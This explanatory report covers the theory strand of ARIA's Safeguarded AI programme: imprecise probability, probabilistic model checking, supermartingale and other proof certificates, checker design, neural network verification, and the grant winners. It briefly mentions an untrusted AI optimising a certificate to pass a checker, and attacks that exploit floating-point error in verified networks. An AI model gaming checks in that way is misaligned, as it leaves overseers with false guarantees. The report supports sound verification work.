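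### Joining uncertain models

Staton's funded project at Oxford, *Employing Categorical Probability Towards Safe AI*, is about a branch of category theory in which the arrows are random processes. For a finite set of outcomes, an arrow is a table of probabilities, and composing two arrows means multiplying their tables. Participants at the programme's first workshop had noticed that the standard way of combining probability with Knightian uncertainty was awkward for programming, because the order of two unrelated instructions could change the result, and they asked whether variable names might help.

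Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, showed that names do help. In their example, a fair coin is flipped. An unknown factor decides between red and green after heads, and between red and blue after tails. If the same factor makes both decisions, the extreme cases are certain red, or green and blue with equal chances. Separate factors also allow red and green with equal chances, or red and blue with equal chances.

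If green scores 10, blue −10 and red 0, the average score is exactly 0 with one shared factor but can be anything from −5 to 5 with two separate factors.

Programmers normally expect that they can swap two independent instructions, delete an unused one, and move an instruction that appears in both branches of an "if" ahead of the "if". Liell-Cock and Staton proved that with unnamed choices these rules turn the first program into the second, so any model that respects the rules must give both programs the same meaning. Their language gives each unknown choice a name, with the same name always referring to the same factor and different names to separate factors. All the rules then hold. They also proved that joining programs in this way never gives a wider credal set than the standard method, and sometimes gives a narrower one. *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning*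 (2025) adapts the approach to string diagrams and adds conditioning, but its language is less expressive.

Liell-Cock and Staton left to later work any program that can make an unlimited number of unknown choices. The stress-level program is one of these, because nobody can say in advance how many steps it will take to reach 0 or 10. Their 2026 software handles a fixed number of choices. Its exact method tries both extremes of each choice, so every additional choice doubles the work. Computing exact bounds is "#P-hard" in general, which makes it at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. A faster method passes intervals through the calculation but doesn't track which unknowns are shared, so in the example above it gives −5 to 5 when the right answer is 0.

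Radu Calinescu's group at York, whose ARIA project is called ULTIMATE, starts from existing tools instead of a new language. In probabilistic model checking, software explores the states of a model and computes the probability of a given event. The standard tools analyse one model at a time. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) presents software for analysing several models of different kinds that depend on one another.

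The main example is a robot that helps a person with limited mobility put on a coat. The first model gives the probability that the robot picks up the coat within 90 seconds. The second covers the AI system that judges whether the person is all right, using a fast image classifier, a slower and more accurate one, or both. The third covers the controller that decides how often to use each classifier. The fourth covers the dressing itself, where the robot can go slowly or quickly but cannot observe the person's true state.

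The second and third models depend on each other, since the system's accuracy depends on which classifier the controller uses, and the controller chooses a classifier according to accuracy. The software expresses this circular dependence as a set of equations, solves them, and then finds the way of dressing that is least likely to fail. The calculation took about three seconds on a laptop, and calculating the properties in the other four case studies also took seconds.

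These were small cases, including a fleet of two robots and a seven-by-seven grid. The software also estimates each outside quantity, such as the rate at which the robot picks up coats, as a single number from data or expert knowledge. Calinescu and colleagues repeated some calculations with a range of values. This shows how sensitive a result is to those values but, unlike a credal set, does not give a guarantee for every value in the range.

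Kammar leads a project at Edinburgh on the "core representation underlying safeguarded AI". Its short name, Qbs4Safety, refers to quasi-Borel spaces. One result from the grant is about symmetry and does not involve probability. Mathematicians often prove one case and say that the others follow "without loss of generality". *Mathematical foundations for symmetric programming and reasoning* (Kammar and Pretnar, 2026) describes what a computer would need to do the same. The computer uses a symmetry to turn the input into a standard case, solves that case, and reverses the symmetry on the answer. In the puzzle game 2048, a programmer can write the rule for sliding tiles to the left and get the other three directions by rotating the board. The paper shows when this procedure gives the only answer that respects the symmetry.

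The stress level has a symmetry of this kind. Inverting the scale and swapping p with 1 − p turns failure into shutdown, so a proof of the formula for failure also gives the formula for shutdown. Kammar and Pretnar have not yet built their method into a programming language or proof assistant, so it is unknown how much work it would save on a large world model.

### When the guarantee is too weak

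The main difficulty with worst-case guarantees is that wide uncertainty can make them useless. If the engineer can say only that p never exceeds some limit, the guarantee for the stress level depends heavily on that limit:

| Highest possible p | Guaranteed limit on the chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.000014 |
| 0.3 | 0.00093 |
| 0.4 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 |

The system may be the same in every row. An engineer who cannot rule out p = 0.5 can promise only that it will fail no more than one time in five, even if the true failure rate is 1 in 70,000. A world model of a power grid would have many uncertain quantities like p, and treating shared causes as separate would further widen the range of possible failure rates. Named choices prevent that extra widening, but they don't narrow a range that was too wide to begin with.

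The most obvious remedy is to collect data. Suppose the engineer records 1,000 steps and sees 250 rises. A standard 95% confidence interval puts p between about 0.223 and 0.277, and the upper end gives a limit of 0.0004. However, one in twenty intervals calculated this way misses the true value, and that risk is far larger than the risk the guarantee covers. At 99.99% confidence, the interval reaches about 0.303 and the limit rises to about 0.001. So a thousand observations are still enough to give a useful limit in this example, provided that p stays the same after the engineer stops recording.

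Vanessa Kosoy works on learning when that proviso fails. ARIA funds her project, *Learning-Theoretic AI Safety*, through the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience. ARIA noted in the 2024 thesis that she and Alexander Appel, starting from AI safety, had independently arrived at much the same mathematical structure as computer scientists who were combining probability with nondeterminism.

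*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among several options, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Each option has a fixed credal set that the agent does not know. After each choice, an adversary picks any distribution from the chosen option's set. Suppose option A pays out with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9, and option B with a probability of exactly 0.5. The best guaranteed average is 0.5, from B. "Regret" is how far the agent's total falls short of what that average would have earned.

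Kosoy gives an algorithm with a proven upper limit on regret for certain families of credal sets, and proves for some special cases that no algorithm can get regret below a stated limit. The agent gradually learns how bad each option can get, and doesn't need to predict what the adversary will do next. More data will not shrink A's range, because the range is a property of A. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) points out that this target is easier to reach than the usual one in a related branch of learning theory, where the agent is compared with whichever choice turns out best in hindsight.

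The theory also allows for very incomplete models. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy consider models that specify one recommended action for each situation, set a lower limit on how well it will turn out on average, and leave the results of all other actions open. An agent can use such a model without a full description of the world. Kosoy, who thanks ARIA and three other funders in *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), proves theorems about learning over many rounds, but an agent has to make mistakes to learn. For a power grid, some of those mistakes would have to happen in simulation.

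Another response is to change what is guaranteed. In the thesis, ARIA suggested limiting the probability that an AI controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. A blackout that a storm would have caused anyway would then not count against the controller. ARIA also pointed to a decision rule by Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung, which weights some distributions more than others and compares each action with the best one available under each distribution. Such rules are less pessimistic, but somebody has to choose the weights, and the result is no longer a simple limit on the probability of harm.

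Engineers can also assume a narrow range and watch for signs that it is wrong. ARIA planned monitors that would compare incoming data with the world model, and especially with the assumptions behind a safety proof, while the system was running. For the stress level, a monitor might shut the system down if the level rises in each of the first five steps, from 2 to 7. With p = 0.3, this monitor would raise a false alarm about once in 400 starts. Requiring fewer rises would leave more time to act but cause more false alarms, while requiring more rises might make the shutdown come too late, since the level can go from 2 to 10 in eight steps.

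## What did it need from people who work with proofs and proof checkers?

The worst case for the stress level was easy to find because its chance of failure has an exact formula. Most systems have no such formula, so an engineer who wants a guarantee needs other evidence that a computer can check. For random systems, one common kind is a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected value never rises while the system runs.

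### A certificate for the stress level

Suppose somebody proposes this danger score for the levels from 0 to 10:

V(x) = (3/7)¹⁰⁻ˣ

The score is 1 at level 10, where the system has failed, and each level below that multiplies it by 3/7. To check it, one only has to look a single step ahead. With probability p the level rises and the score is multiplied by 7/3. Otherwise the level falls and the score is multiplied by 3/7. The expected score after the step is therefore V(x) times

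(7/3)p + (3/7)(1 − p)

At p = 0.3 this is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, so the expected score stays the same. For any smaller p the total is less than 1 (about 0.81 at p = 0.2), so the expected score falls. Levels 0 and 10 are final, so the score there cannot change.

The expected score can therefore never exceed its starting value, V(2) = (3/7)⁸, or about 0.00114. Every run that fails ends with a score of 1, and no run has a negative score, so the chance of failure can't exceed the expected score and is at most 0.00114. The exact figure for p = 0.3 is 0.00093. The bound is higher because V gives a score of about 0.0002 to level 0, where failure is no longer possible. Subtracting that amount from every score, then rescaling so that level 10 scores 1 again, gives the exact formula.

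The same check works when p changes at every step, as long as p never exceeds 0.3, because the argument doesn't depend on earlier values of p. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) traces the general rule to a 1965 paper by the control theorist Harold Kushner.

Finding V is harder than checking it, which takes only a line of arithmetic for each level. The score x/10 also passes the check, but proves only that the system fails at most one time in five. The score (1/4)¹⁰⁻ˣ would give a much lower limit, about 0.000015, and is valid if p never exceeds 0.2. But at p = 0.3 its expected value rises by 37.5% in a single step, so a checker would reject it. Somebody has to know, or discover by searching, that 3/7 is the best choice among scores of this form.

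### Proofs, certificates and checkers

Even this small example takes three skills that people often treat as one. The first is writing proofs in a proof assistant. The claim that a score like V always limits the chance of failure is a general theorem about random processes. A mistake in it would undermine every guarantee that relied on it, so it is a good theorem to prove in a proof assistant, and somebody has to do that only once.

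Designing certificates means finding evidence that is short and quick to check. A list of every possible history of the stress level would also be evidence, but 100 steps allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ histories. V needs only nine inequalities, one for each level at which the system can still move. The designer has to know the mathematics of the systems, which may be control theory, probability or optimisation, but needs no experience with Lean.

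Building a checker is mostly careful programming. The program has to reject every invalid certificate, including one that an untrusted AI has optimised to get through. Mistakes in this job do the most harm, because a wrong checker gives the engineer a false guarantee, while a stuck proof or a certificate with a weak limit only wastes the engineer's time.

In the theory call, ARIA mainly wanted people who could design certificates and the language for writing them. It hoped the language would support at least two kinds of certificate and leave room for others. The tooling call covered proof checkers. There, ARIA looked for software organisations, especially ones with strong mathematical backgrounds, and required the backend to check proofs. Neither call required experience with a proof assistant as a condition of funding. Using AI to search for proofs was part of the machine-learning area.

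### What the calls asked about Lean

Lean has only a small role in both calls. ARIA told theory applicants to define their problem with several formal criteria that somebody could "in principle" encode in a proof assistant such as Lean 4, but applicants did not have to encode anything. ARIA's example of a success criterion was a promise to prove three properties of some construction, which a mathematician could do on paper. ARIA expected most applicants to have informal criteria as well.

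At that stage, ARIA was not yet looking for software, except for "experimental mathematics", early research code that demonstrated a new idea, and the development of theory in a proof assistant. Theorists could therefore use ARIA funding to work in Lean, but those who had never used it were equally welcome.

Ten months later, the tooling call listed a "Lean 4 language server" among the formats the backend might have to work with. A language server runs in the background while someone writes a proof, and reports which steps have failed and what remains to be proved. Programmers use one through their editor, and an AI agent can use it in much the same way. Connecting a language server to other software requires an engineer who knows how other programs interact with Lean, but not necessarily one who can prove hard theorems in it.

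A proof assistant could in principle check proofs in any of the other formats. Specialised formats are still useful because automatic solvers can produce very long proofs made of simple steps, and a small program written for those steps can usually check them faster.

### The certificate formats

The two calls list much the same kinds of certificate, each from a research community with its own methods:

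| Certificate | What it proves | Who works on it | Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT proof (Alethe, LFSC) | No values satisfy a given set of constraints | Automated reasoning, software verification | Both |
| Branch-and-bound tree | A limit holds in every part of a region | Optimisation, neural network verification | Both |
| Positivity certificate | A polynomial is never negative on a region | Algebra, polynomial optimisation | Both |
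| Barrier certificate | A system never enters an unsafe state | Control theory | Both |
| Supermartingale | An event has a limited probability, or is certain | Stochastic control, verification of probabilistic programs | Theory |
| Well-founded induction | A process cannot go on for ever | Logic, software verification | Theory |
| eRHL proof | How the results of two random programs compare | Cryptography, differential privacy | Tooling |

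An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a set of constraints and either finds values that satisfy them all or reports that there are none. To check V, an engineer can have it search for a p between 0 and 0.3 that makes (7/3)p + (3/7)(1 − p) greater than 1, and it will report that none exists. Solvers are large programs and have bugs, so formats such as Alethe and LFSC record the reasoning behind an answer. Here the record needs only the number 40/21. The expression equals 3/7 + (40/21)p, and multiplying both sides of p ≤ 0.3 by 40/21 shows that it is at most 3/7 + 4/7 = 1. A checker can repeat the multiplication without any information about how the solver found 40/21.

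**Branch and bound** proves a limit by cutting a problem into pieces. From level 5, the chance that the stress level rises and then falls is p(1 − p). Suppose an engineer wants to prove that this is never more than 0.3. A crude method multiplies the largest possible value of p by the largest possible value of 1 − p, which gives 1. Cutting the range of p in half lowers the crude limit to 0.5 on each half, which is still too high. If the engineer keeps halving the pieces that fail, eight pieces are enough. The certificate is the list of pieces, and checking it takes eight multiplications. Problems with many variables can need far more pieces.

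A barrier certificate is a function that is negative at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and cannot go from negative to positive as the system runs. It resembles the Lyapunov functions that Capucci and Myers combined, which show that a system settles down, but it shows that the system never reaches an unsafe state. The stress level has no barrier, because eight rises in a row are always possible from level 2. When failure is unlikely but possible, a supermartingale is the natural substitute. In the "neural" versions that ARIA listed, the function is a neural network.

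The least familiar format on the list is probably eRHL, a logic for comparing two programs that make random choices. Cryptographers often need such comparisons, for example to show that an attacker can hardly tell an encrypted message from random noise. The basic idea is to run both programs on the same random numbers, a pairing that mathematicians call a coupling. For example, two stress levels might both start at 2, one with p = 0.2 and the other with p = 0.3. At each step a computer draws one random number between 0 and 1, and each level rises if the number is below its own p. The level with p = 0.2 can never overtake the other, so it cannot be more likely to fail.

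An earlier logic, pRHL, could handle couplings like this one, but it worked poorly when the two programs drew different numbers of random values. *A quantitative probabilistic relational Hoare logic* (Avanzini, Barthe and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one program draws from a set until the result is acceptable, and another draws directly from the acceptable results. Both programs produce each result with the same probability, but pRHL cannot prove this. eRHL uses numbers in place of true-or-false statements about the programs before and after they run. A proof shows that, under some coupling, the expected value of the number after the programs run is no more than the number before. Avanzini and colleagues prove that eRHL is complete for several purposes, including showing that two programs are equivalent and measuring how far apart their results are. This means that every true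 statement of these kinds has a proof, as long as both programs finish with probability 1.

Safeguarded AI could use Avanzini and colleagues' logic, eRHL, to show that simplifying a world model has not changed its probabilities. However, they deal only with discrete distributions, so the logic doesn't directly cover a quantity that varies continuously, such as the frequency of a power grid. The formats that ARIA lists separately can also overlap. VCVio's *Quantitative Relational Program Logic (eRHL)* documents a version of the logic inside Lean, so one team could supply both.

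ARIA wanted to certify statements that combined inequalities between probabilities at different times and held for every starting state in a given set. A typical statement about the stress level might be that, from any starting level up to 3, the chance of failure by step 1,000 is below one in a hundred and the chance of a safe shutdown by then is above nine in ten.

### Certificates that a computer finds

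ARIA funded a theory project, *Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic*, led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham. Temporal logic is a language for requirements that unfold over time. Giacobbe often works with Alessandro Abate's group at Oxford, and their method is older than the programme, so ARIA was hiring from an established specialism. In *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020), Abate, Ahmed and colleagues trained neural networks to act as Lyapunov functions. An SMT solver either proved that a network was valid or returned counterexamples for more training.

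In their 2025 paper, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy extend supermartingales to any requirement that temporal logic can express. They use one certificate to prove an upper limit on the chance that the system ever leaves some region of its states, and another to show that it is certain to meet the requirement if it stays inside.

In one of their examples, a gambler starts with 10 coins and at each turn wins one with probability 0.51 or else loses one. The gambler's chance of eventually losing everything is about 0.67. A certificate that covers the game only while the gambler has fewer than 50 coins proves that the chance is at least 0.62, and raising the cut-off to 200 improves this lower bound to 0.6702. Abate and colleagues prove that some region always brings the bound as close to the true chance as one likes. In a system with finitely many states, some region gives the exact answer.

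The theorem shows that a good region exists, but somebody still has to find it and the functions that go with it. Their software looks for polynomial functions, again using an SMT solver. For the gambler's ruin, it proved a chance of at least 0.38 in about nine seconds with polynomials of degree 2, and at least 0.62 in 88 seconds with degree 5. In another test, the gambler starts with 50 coins and tries to reach 100 before dropping below 10. The true chance of success is about 0.83. With degree 5, the software took a minute to place it between 0.807 and 0.880. With degree 2, it could show only that the chance was at least 0.61. Both examples track a single number, the gambler's fortune.

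Neural networks are more flexible than polynomials. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024), which ARIA partly funded, used them as certificates for computer hardware. One example is a controller for a buffer, a temporary store for data packets, which must repeatedly become full and become empty. To prove that it does, the researchers look for a number that drops at every step the controller spends waiting and never rises between those steps. The number cannot drop for ever, so each wait must end, which is an argument by well-founded induction.

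They trained a small network to produce such a number from random simulations of the hardware, then asked an SMT solver whether any possible step broke the rules. They tried this on 194 tasks from ten hardware designs, with a limit of five hours per task, and compared it with existing tools:

| Tool | Tasks solved, out of 194 |
|---|---|
| Neural certificates | 180 |
| Leading commercial tool | 156 |
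| nuXmv (academic) | 117 |
| ABC (academic) | 57 |

The new method solved none of the ten tasks based on a video display design, because training got stuck, while the commercial tool solved them all. It also took minutes on tasks for a simple serial transmitter that the older tools finished in under a second. None of the tasks involved chance. All the designs were common textbook patterns, and Giacobbe and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to other work.

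On 97% of the tasks, the solver also took longer to verify the network than the computer had taken to train it. The solver examines every possible step of a circuit, so verification is itself a search. A proof certificate is meant to be easy to check, so the trained network is only part of what the programme means by one. The solver would also have to write out its reasoning in a format such as Alethe so that a small program could confirm the result. This is another reason for a checking team to include people who know SMT solvers well.

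*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by Agustín Martínez Suñé, the programme's Science and Technology Lead, may offer a way to get certificates from ordinary machine learning. In reinforcement learning, a computer learns by trial and error to collect rewards. It often estimates a "value function", the total future reward it can expect from each state, with later rewards counting for less. If the reward comes only at a target, the expected value rises as the system approaches it. Subtracting the value from a large constant gives a number that falls on average until the system arrives, as a supermartingale should. Abate and colleagues prove that, with suitable rewards, this works for any requirement in temporal logic, provided the system is certain to meet the requirement and does not take too long on average.

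Abate and colleagues tested the idea on a robot in a 20-by-20-cell maze. The robot moves in the intended direction two-thirds of the time and otherwise slips to one side. For each of eight requirements, they tested one set of instructions that always succeeds and one that sometimes fails. All eight successful sets produced valid certificates, and none of the others did. The certificates can show that success is certain, but they don't put a limit, such as one in a thousand, on the chance of failure. They also calculated the values exactly, which is possible for a small maze. In a large or continuous system, a neural network would have to approximate the values, and they leave open how to repair a certificate when the approximation is slightly wrong. If somebody solves that problem, machine-learning researchers could do much of the searching that now requires a specialist in certificates.

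### The size of network that a proof can cover

The certificate networks in the hardware tests had two hidden layers, of 8 and 5 neurons, while ARIA's target for its language was a network of 100 million parameters. The sizes aren't directly comparable, because the small networks were evidence about a circuit, while the large one would be the AI system that evidence is needed about. Still, they show how far the funded examples are from proofs about large AI systems.

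Many networks are built from neurons that output zero when their total input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. If it is known which neurons are passing their input on, the network reduces to simple linear arithmetic. ARIA wanted the language to use this structure. A network with 10 such neurons has at most 1,024 on-off patterns, but one with 1,000 could have more than 10³⁰⁰. Verification tools use branch and bound and similar methods to avoid checking most of the patterns, though they can still fail on a large network.

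ARIA also funded a project on this problem, *Hyper-optimised Tensor Contraction for Neural Networks Verification*, led by Stefano Gogioso of the company Hashberg. Tensor contraction means multiplying and adding up large arrays of numbers, and doing the operations in a good order can save a lot of computing.

The programme's design also makes the problem smaller. When ARIA opened the theory call, it considered backup controllers the most promising way to certify an autonomous system. A backup only has to keep the system safe for a short time, from any state the main AI could soon reach. It can be far smaller than the main AI, and nobody has to prove anything about the main AI's internals.

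A correct proof about a network may not apply to the software that runs it. Verifiers usually treat a network's parameters as exact numbers, while computers round after almost every operation, so an output proved to be just inside a safety limit can fall outside it when the software runs. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, by Jia and Rinard, is about attacks that use this gap. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) cites it, along with work by Isac and colleagues on verifiers that produce proofs of their answers. The hardware researchers avoided the problem by converting each trained network to whole-number arithmetic and checking the converted version.

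In the tooling call, ARIA said that the backend team might have to turn a verified controller into a program, with high assurance that the program computes exactly the function in the proof. This work requires someone who understands compilers and computer arithmetic as well as logic. When a proof fails, the backend should also return a counterexample or a useful error message, so that an AI agent can try again.

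The checker itself can contain mistakes, and one remedy is to prove it correct. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) lists work by Desmartin, Komendantskaya and colleagues towards such a checker for neural networks. Building one takes all three skills: understanding the certificates, writing the program that checks them, and proving in a proof assistant that the program never accepts a bad certificate.

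## Who applied for the theory grants, and who won them?

ARIA lists 22 theory projects, though it expected to fund at most 16 when it opened the call in April 2024. The list names each project, its lead and the lead's institution, but not the grant amounts. If the projects shared the first year's £3.5m equally, each received about £160,000, enough for one or two researchers.

In its review of 2024, ARIA counted 82 funded teams across the agency, with £110m under contract. If all 22 theory projects were among them, theorists led more than a quarter of ARIA's teams and received about 3% of the contracted money.

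### The applicants

ARIA does not appear to have published how many people applied for theory grants, how many it shortlisted or why it turned anyone down. ARIA's *AI in Science* reports that a later call for autonomous "AI scientists" drew 245 applications, the most for any ARIA call up to then, so the theory call must have drawn fewer. If all 22 projects came from the theory call, at least 9% of its applicants succeeded, compared with 5% in the AI scientists call, where ARIA funded 12 projects. The theory call's success rate could be much higher; with 60 applicants, for example, it would have been more than a third.

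Agency-wide totals help even less. ARIA received 1,714 proposals in 2024 and carried out 6,856 reviews, exactly four per proposal, which is the minimum number of readers for a full proposal. Dividing the 82 funded teams by the 1,714 proposals gives 4.8%, but this isn't a reliable success rate because ARIA had probably not decided on every proposal by the end of the year. ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2024–25* says that more than 30% of shortlisted applicants across the agency came from startups or industry.

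Members of the public cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to get the missing numbers because ARIA is exempt from it, according to the agency's *Reporting and policies*. ARIA publishes its contracts and financial transactions every quarter and still accepts requests about its environmental impact, but neither covers unsuccessful applications. While Parliament was debating the agency's creation, the government argued that freedom of information requests were the wrong way to scrutinise a body with so few staff. A member of the House of Lords replied that the exemption would "engender mistrust", according to Research Professional News' *Peer says exempting Aria from FOI rules engenders mistrust* (2021). ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) lists 86 staff in March 2026.

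Unsuccessful applicants may have lacked the skill, proposed something too close to another project or misjudged the scope, but no public evidence shows which of these was common. The applicants themselves may not know much more, since ARIA says its feedback ranges from comments on a single application to general themes from all of them.

It is also unclear how widely news of the call spread. Applications were open for just under seven weeks. Shortly before the deadline, someone with no connection to ARIA advertised the call on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, in a post called *ARIA's Safeguarded AI grant program is accepting*. The writer had not seen anyone else post about it. Mathematicians close to the programme may have had more warning, since its first workshop was four months before the call opened.

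### What applicants had to show

One applicant asked what ARIA's "formal criteria" meant for someone designing a language. ARIA answered that the applicant should state the theorems they hoped to prove, the kind that would be the main result of a paper. It suggested dividing a proposal about equally between one or two new ideas, the criteria for success, and alternative approaches and their faults.

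ARIA wanted applicants to discuss alternatives without making a sales pitch. Ideally, an applicant would describe three versions of an idea that looked equally good at first, show that one was worse, and explain the trade-offs between the other two. The applicant could leave the choice between those two open, with specific questions to investigate during the project.

Applicants did not need to know machine learning. ARIA planned to build the neural parts of its system in the machine-learning area and the symbolic parts, such as languages and proof checkers, in the theory and tooling areas. It was also willing to give up decidability, so the language could express claims that no fixed procedure can always settle. ARIA welcomed ideas from model checking, control and theorem proving, but it wanted automation to come from AI tools instead of fixed algorithms or people writing proofs by hand,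 so a proposed certificate format could be good even if no human would want to use it.

In the call, ARIA asked applicants to explain how their problem differed from the research they would do without its money. It wanted work that was mostly still to be done, and it was unlikely to support an approach that fitted badly with probability or causal models. These demands suited applicants who knew a field well enough to see where its methods failed. Early-career researchers were welcome to lead projects, but applicants who had already published in the area would probably have found the proposal easier to write.

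### The winners

The table groups the projects by their main skill, judged from their titles and published work. A project counts as category theory if it mainly uses tools from that field, even if it also concerns probability or programming. The other projects are listed under the field whose problem they address. The last column gives each project's status on ARIA's list in August 2026.

| Lead | Institution | Main skill | Status |
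|---|---|---|---|
| Filippo Bonchi | University of Pisa | Category theory | Active |
| Matteo Capucci | Independent | Category theory | Active |
| David Corfield | Independent | Category theory | Active |
| Nicola Gambino | University of Manchester | Category theory | Active |
| Jade Master, Zans Mihejevs | Glasgow Lab for AI Verification (GLAIVE) | Category theory | Closed |
| David Jaz Myers | Topos Research UK | Category theory | Active |
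| Pawel Sobocinski | Tallinn University of Technology | Category theory | Active |
| Sam Staton | University of Oxford | Category theory | Active |
| Fabio Zanasi | University College London | Category theory | Closed |
| Alessandro Abate | University of Oxford | Verification | Active |
| Radu Calinescu | University of York | Verification | Active |
| Mirco Giacobbe | University of Birmingham | Verification | Active |
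| Stefano Gogioso | Hashberg | Verification | Closed |
| Alexandra Silva | University College London, Cornell University | Verification | Closed |
| Amar Hadzihasanovic | Tallinn University of Technology | Concurrency | Active |
| Alex Kavvos | University of Bristol | Concurrency | Active |
| Nobuko Yoshida | University of Oxford | Concurrency | Closed |
| Ohad Kammar | University of Edinburgh | Programming languages and logic | Closed |
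| Ekaterina Komendantskaya, Robert Atkey | Southampton and Heriot-Watt, Strathclyde | Programming languages and logic | Active |
| Vineet Rajani, Dominic Orchard | University of Kent | Programming languages and logic | Active |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience | Learning theory | Closed |
| Fernando Rosas | University of Sussex | Complex systems | Active |

Nine projects are in category theory, five in verification, and three each in concurrency and programming languages. Concurrency is the study of systems in which many things happen at once. The projects in this area include Yoshida's on protocols for programs that exchange messages, and Kavvos's on event structures, which record which events must come before others and which cannot both happen. Rosas's project uses computational mechanics, a method for finding the smallest model that predicts a process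 as well as its whole history would.

The rule favours category theory. Four of its nine projects could just as well be counted under other fields, because Staton, Zanasi and Sobocinski also work on probability, and Master and Mihejevs's project is about programming. Moving those four would leave category theory with five projects, the same number as verification. Even with all nine, category theory has only 41% of the awards, compared with seven of the eleven themes in the call, so ARIA did fund other approaches.

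Probability is the most common topic among the projects. Eight titles refer to it with words such as "stochastic", "randomised" or "supermartingale", and Kammar's project also concerns probability, though its title contains no such word. These nine projects fall into four of the six groups in the table, because specialists in model checking, type theory and category theory can all work on random systems.

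No title refers to an industry such as energy or medicine. ARIA says the group combines several kinds of mathematics with the expertise needed to make the different approaches compatible and practical to compute. It looked for industry specialists in its applications call instead.

Thirteen projects have leads at British universities, three at universities abroad and four at other organisations. Independent researchers lead the remaining two. Oxford has three projects, and University College London and Tallinn have two each. ARIA allowed several proposals from one institution if the ideas were different.

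The theory area depended more on universities than ARIA's other work did. Universities lead 16 of its 22 projects, or 73%. Across the whole agency, according to ARIA, they received 47% of funding by value in 2024–25, and companies received 43%. Universities surely lead so many theory projects partly because they employ most of the people who do this kind of mathematics. The licence terms may also have put companies off, because ARIA required theory Creators to publish their results openly, release any software under permissive licences and promise not to use patents aggressively.

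Individuals won two of the 22 theory awards, a relatively high share given that they account for only 0.4% of the agency's funding by value. ARIA also reports that it helped create a new AI research startup in Glasgow. It does not name the company, but GLAIVE fits the description.

### Where the leads came from

Three projects have two leads, so the list names 25 people. Kosoy is the clearest example of a lead who had already worked in AI safety, having come to imprecise probability from there.

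Abate, Giacobbe and Komendantskaya had already combined neural networks with formal verification. This work is close to AI safety, but it usually involves checking whether a particular network or controller meets a stated requirement, and the systems are small. Kammar and Staton came from the theory of programming languages, and Calinescu from probabilistic model checking. Yoshida is known for session types, which check that programs exchanging messages follow an agreed protocol.

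Others worked in fields further from AI. Bonchi, Sobocinski and Zanasi had worked together for years on string diagrams, including diagrams for signal-processing circuits. Myers and Capucci are category theorists, Corfield is a philosopher of mathematics, and Rosas studies information and complex systems, including the brain.

ARIA was therefore mostly paying people from older fields to work on a new problem, as its question about their normal research implied. This gave it access to decades of work on probability, programs and proofs. It also meant that few of the leads had spent much time on how an advanced AI might cause harm, so the programme needed somebody else to connect the mathematics to those harms.

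### Collaboration as part of the job

Since applicants did not have to know all the mathematics, their results would fit together only if they learned from one another. ARIA expected theory Creators to meet every quarter and spend much of that time making their abstractions compatible. A Creator who wanted to change the problem had to discuss it with the Programme Director, and probably with other Creators.

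ARIA also planned to survey all the programme's Creators confidentially twice a year. The survey would cover whether other theorists were using a Creator's results, whether the Creator was using theirs, how collaborative they found the Creator, and whether people outside the programme were excited by the work. ARIA said these measures were meant to approximate each Creator's "Shapley value".

The Shapley value is a way of dividing a group's achievement among its members. A member's Shapley value is the average amount it adds on joining the group, over every possible order of joining. Suppose a modelling language is worth 4 by itself, a certificate format is worth nothing without a language, and the two together are worth 10. If the language comes first, it adds 4 and the format adds 6. If the format comes first, it adds nothing and the language adds 10. The language's Shapley value is the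 average of 4 and 10, which is 7, and the format's is the average of 6 and 0, which is 3.

By this measure, a theorist gets credit for work that is useful only in combination with somebody else's. An elegant theory that nobody can connect to the rest gets little credit, even if it would make a good paper. But the survey could only approximate this measure, and peers may rate a familiar subject higher than an obscure one that turns out to matter later. The Creators also had reason to see one another as rivals, because they would compete for a smaller second round of funding.

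ARIA discouraged joint proposals from several institutions unless the groups were likely to work together about once a week. It held no event where applicants could find partners, but it offered to introduce people who identified a gap in their team. Komendantskaya and Atkey's project won a grant even though it spans several universities.

ARIA also expected the theorists to turn problems from industry into formal ones, help the backend team work out what its software had to do, and teach the machine-learning researchers about the theorists' languages. To spread the mathematics further, it invited people who made videos, interactive tutorials and blog posts to apply, provided they would spend substantial time working with the researchers. None of the 22 titles describes a teaching project, though Corfield's *Philosophical Applied Category Theory* may come closest.

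### Posts paid for by the grants

The list of leads understates how many people the grants employed. Myers's team, for example, includes Libkind and Spivak, who are not on the list. ARIA let applicants budget for postdoctoral researchers and research associates they had not yet chosen. If applicants already had someone in mind, ARIA asked for that person's details and the share of their time the project would take.

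The leads chose the skills of later hires, which matters because a broad project can need several kinds of people. For example, a group that extends a model checker needs programmers as well as probabilists, and a category theorist who wants to test an idea in software may need to hire a programmer.

The timetable made it difficult to hire new researchers. ARIA planned to tell applicants the result on 10 July 2024 and sign contracts within eight weeks, and the first phase could not run beyond September 2025. A university that advertised a post after signing could offer about a year's work at most, less the time spent recruiting. Groups that already employed suitable researchers had an advantage because they could start at once. Because the contracts were short, ARIA also preferred to pay for cloud computing instead of hardware.

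### After the first year

ARIA intended to decide in March 2025 whether to fund a second phase, from September 2025 to September 2026, with an estimated budget of £1.9m. Existing Creators would have to apply again, and newcomers could compete with them. After the exploratory first phase, the second was to concentrate on a single, coherent solution.

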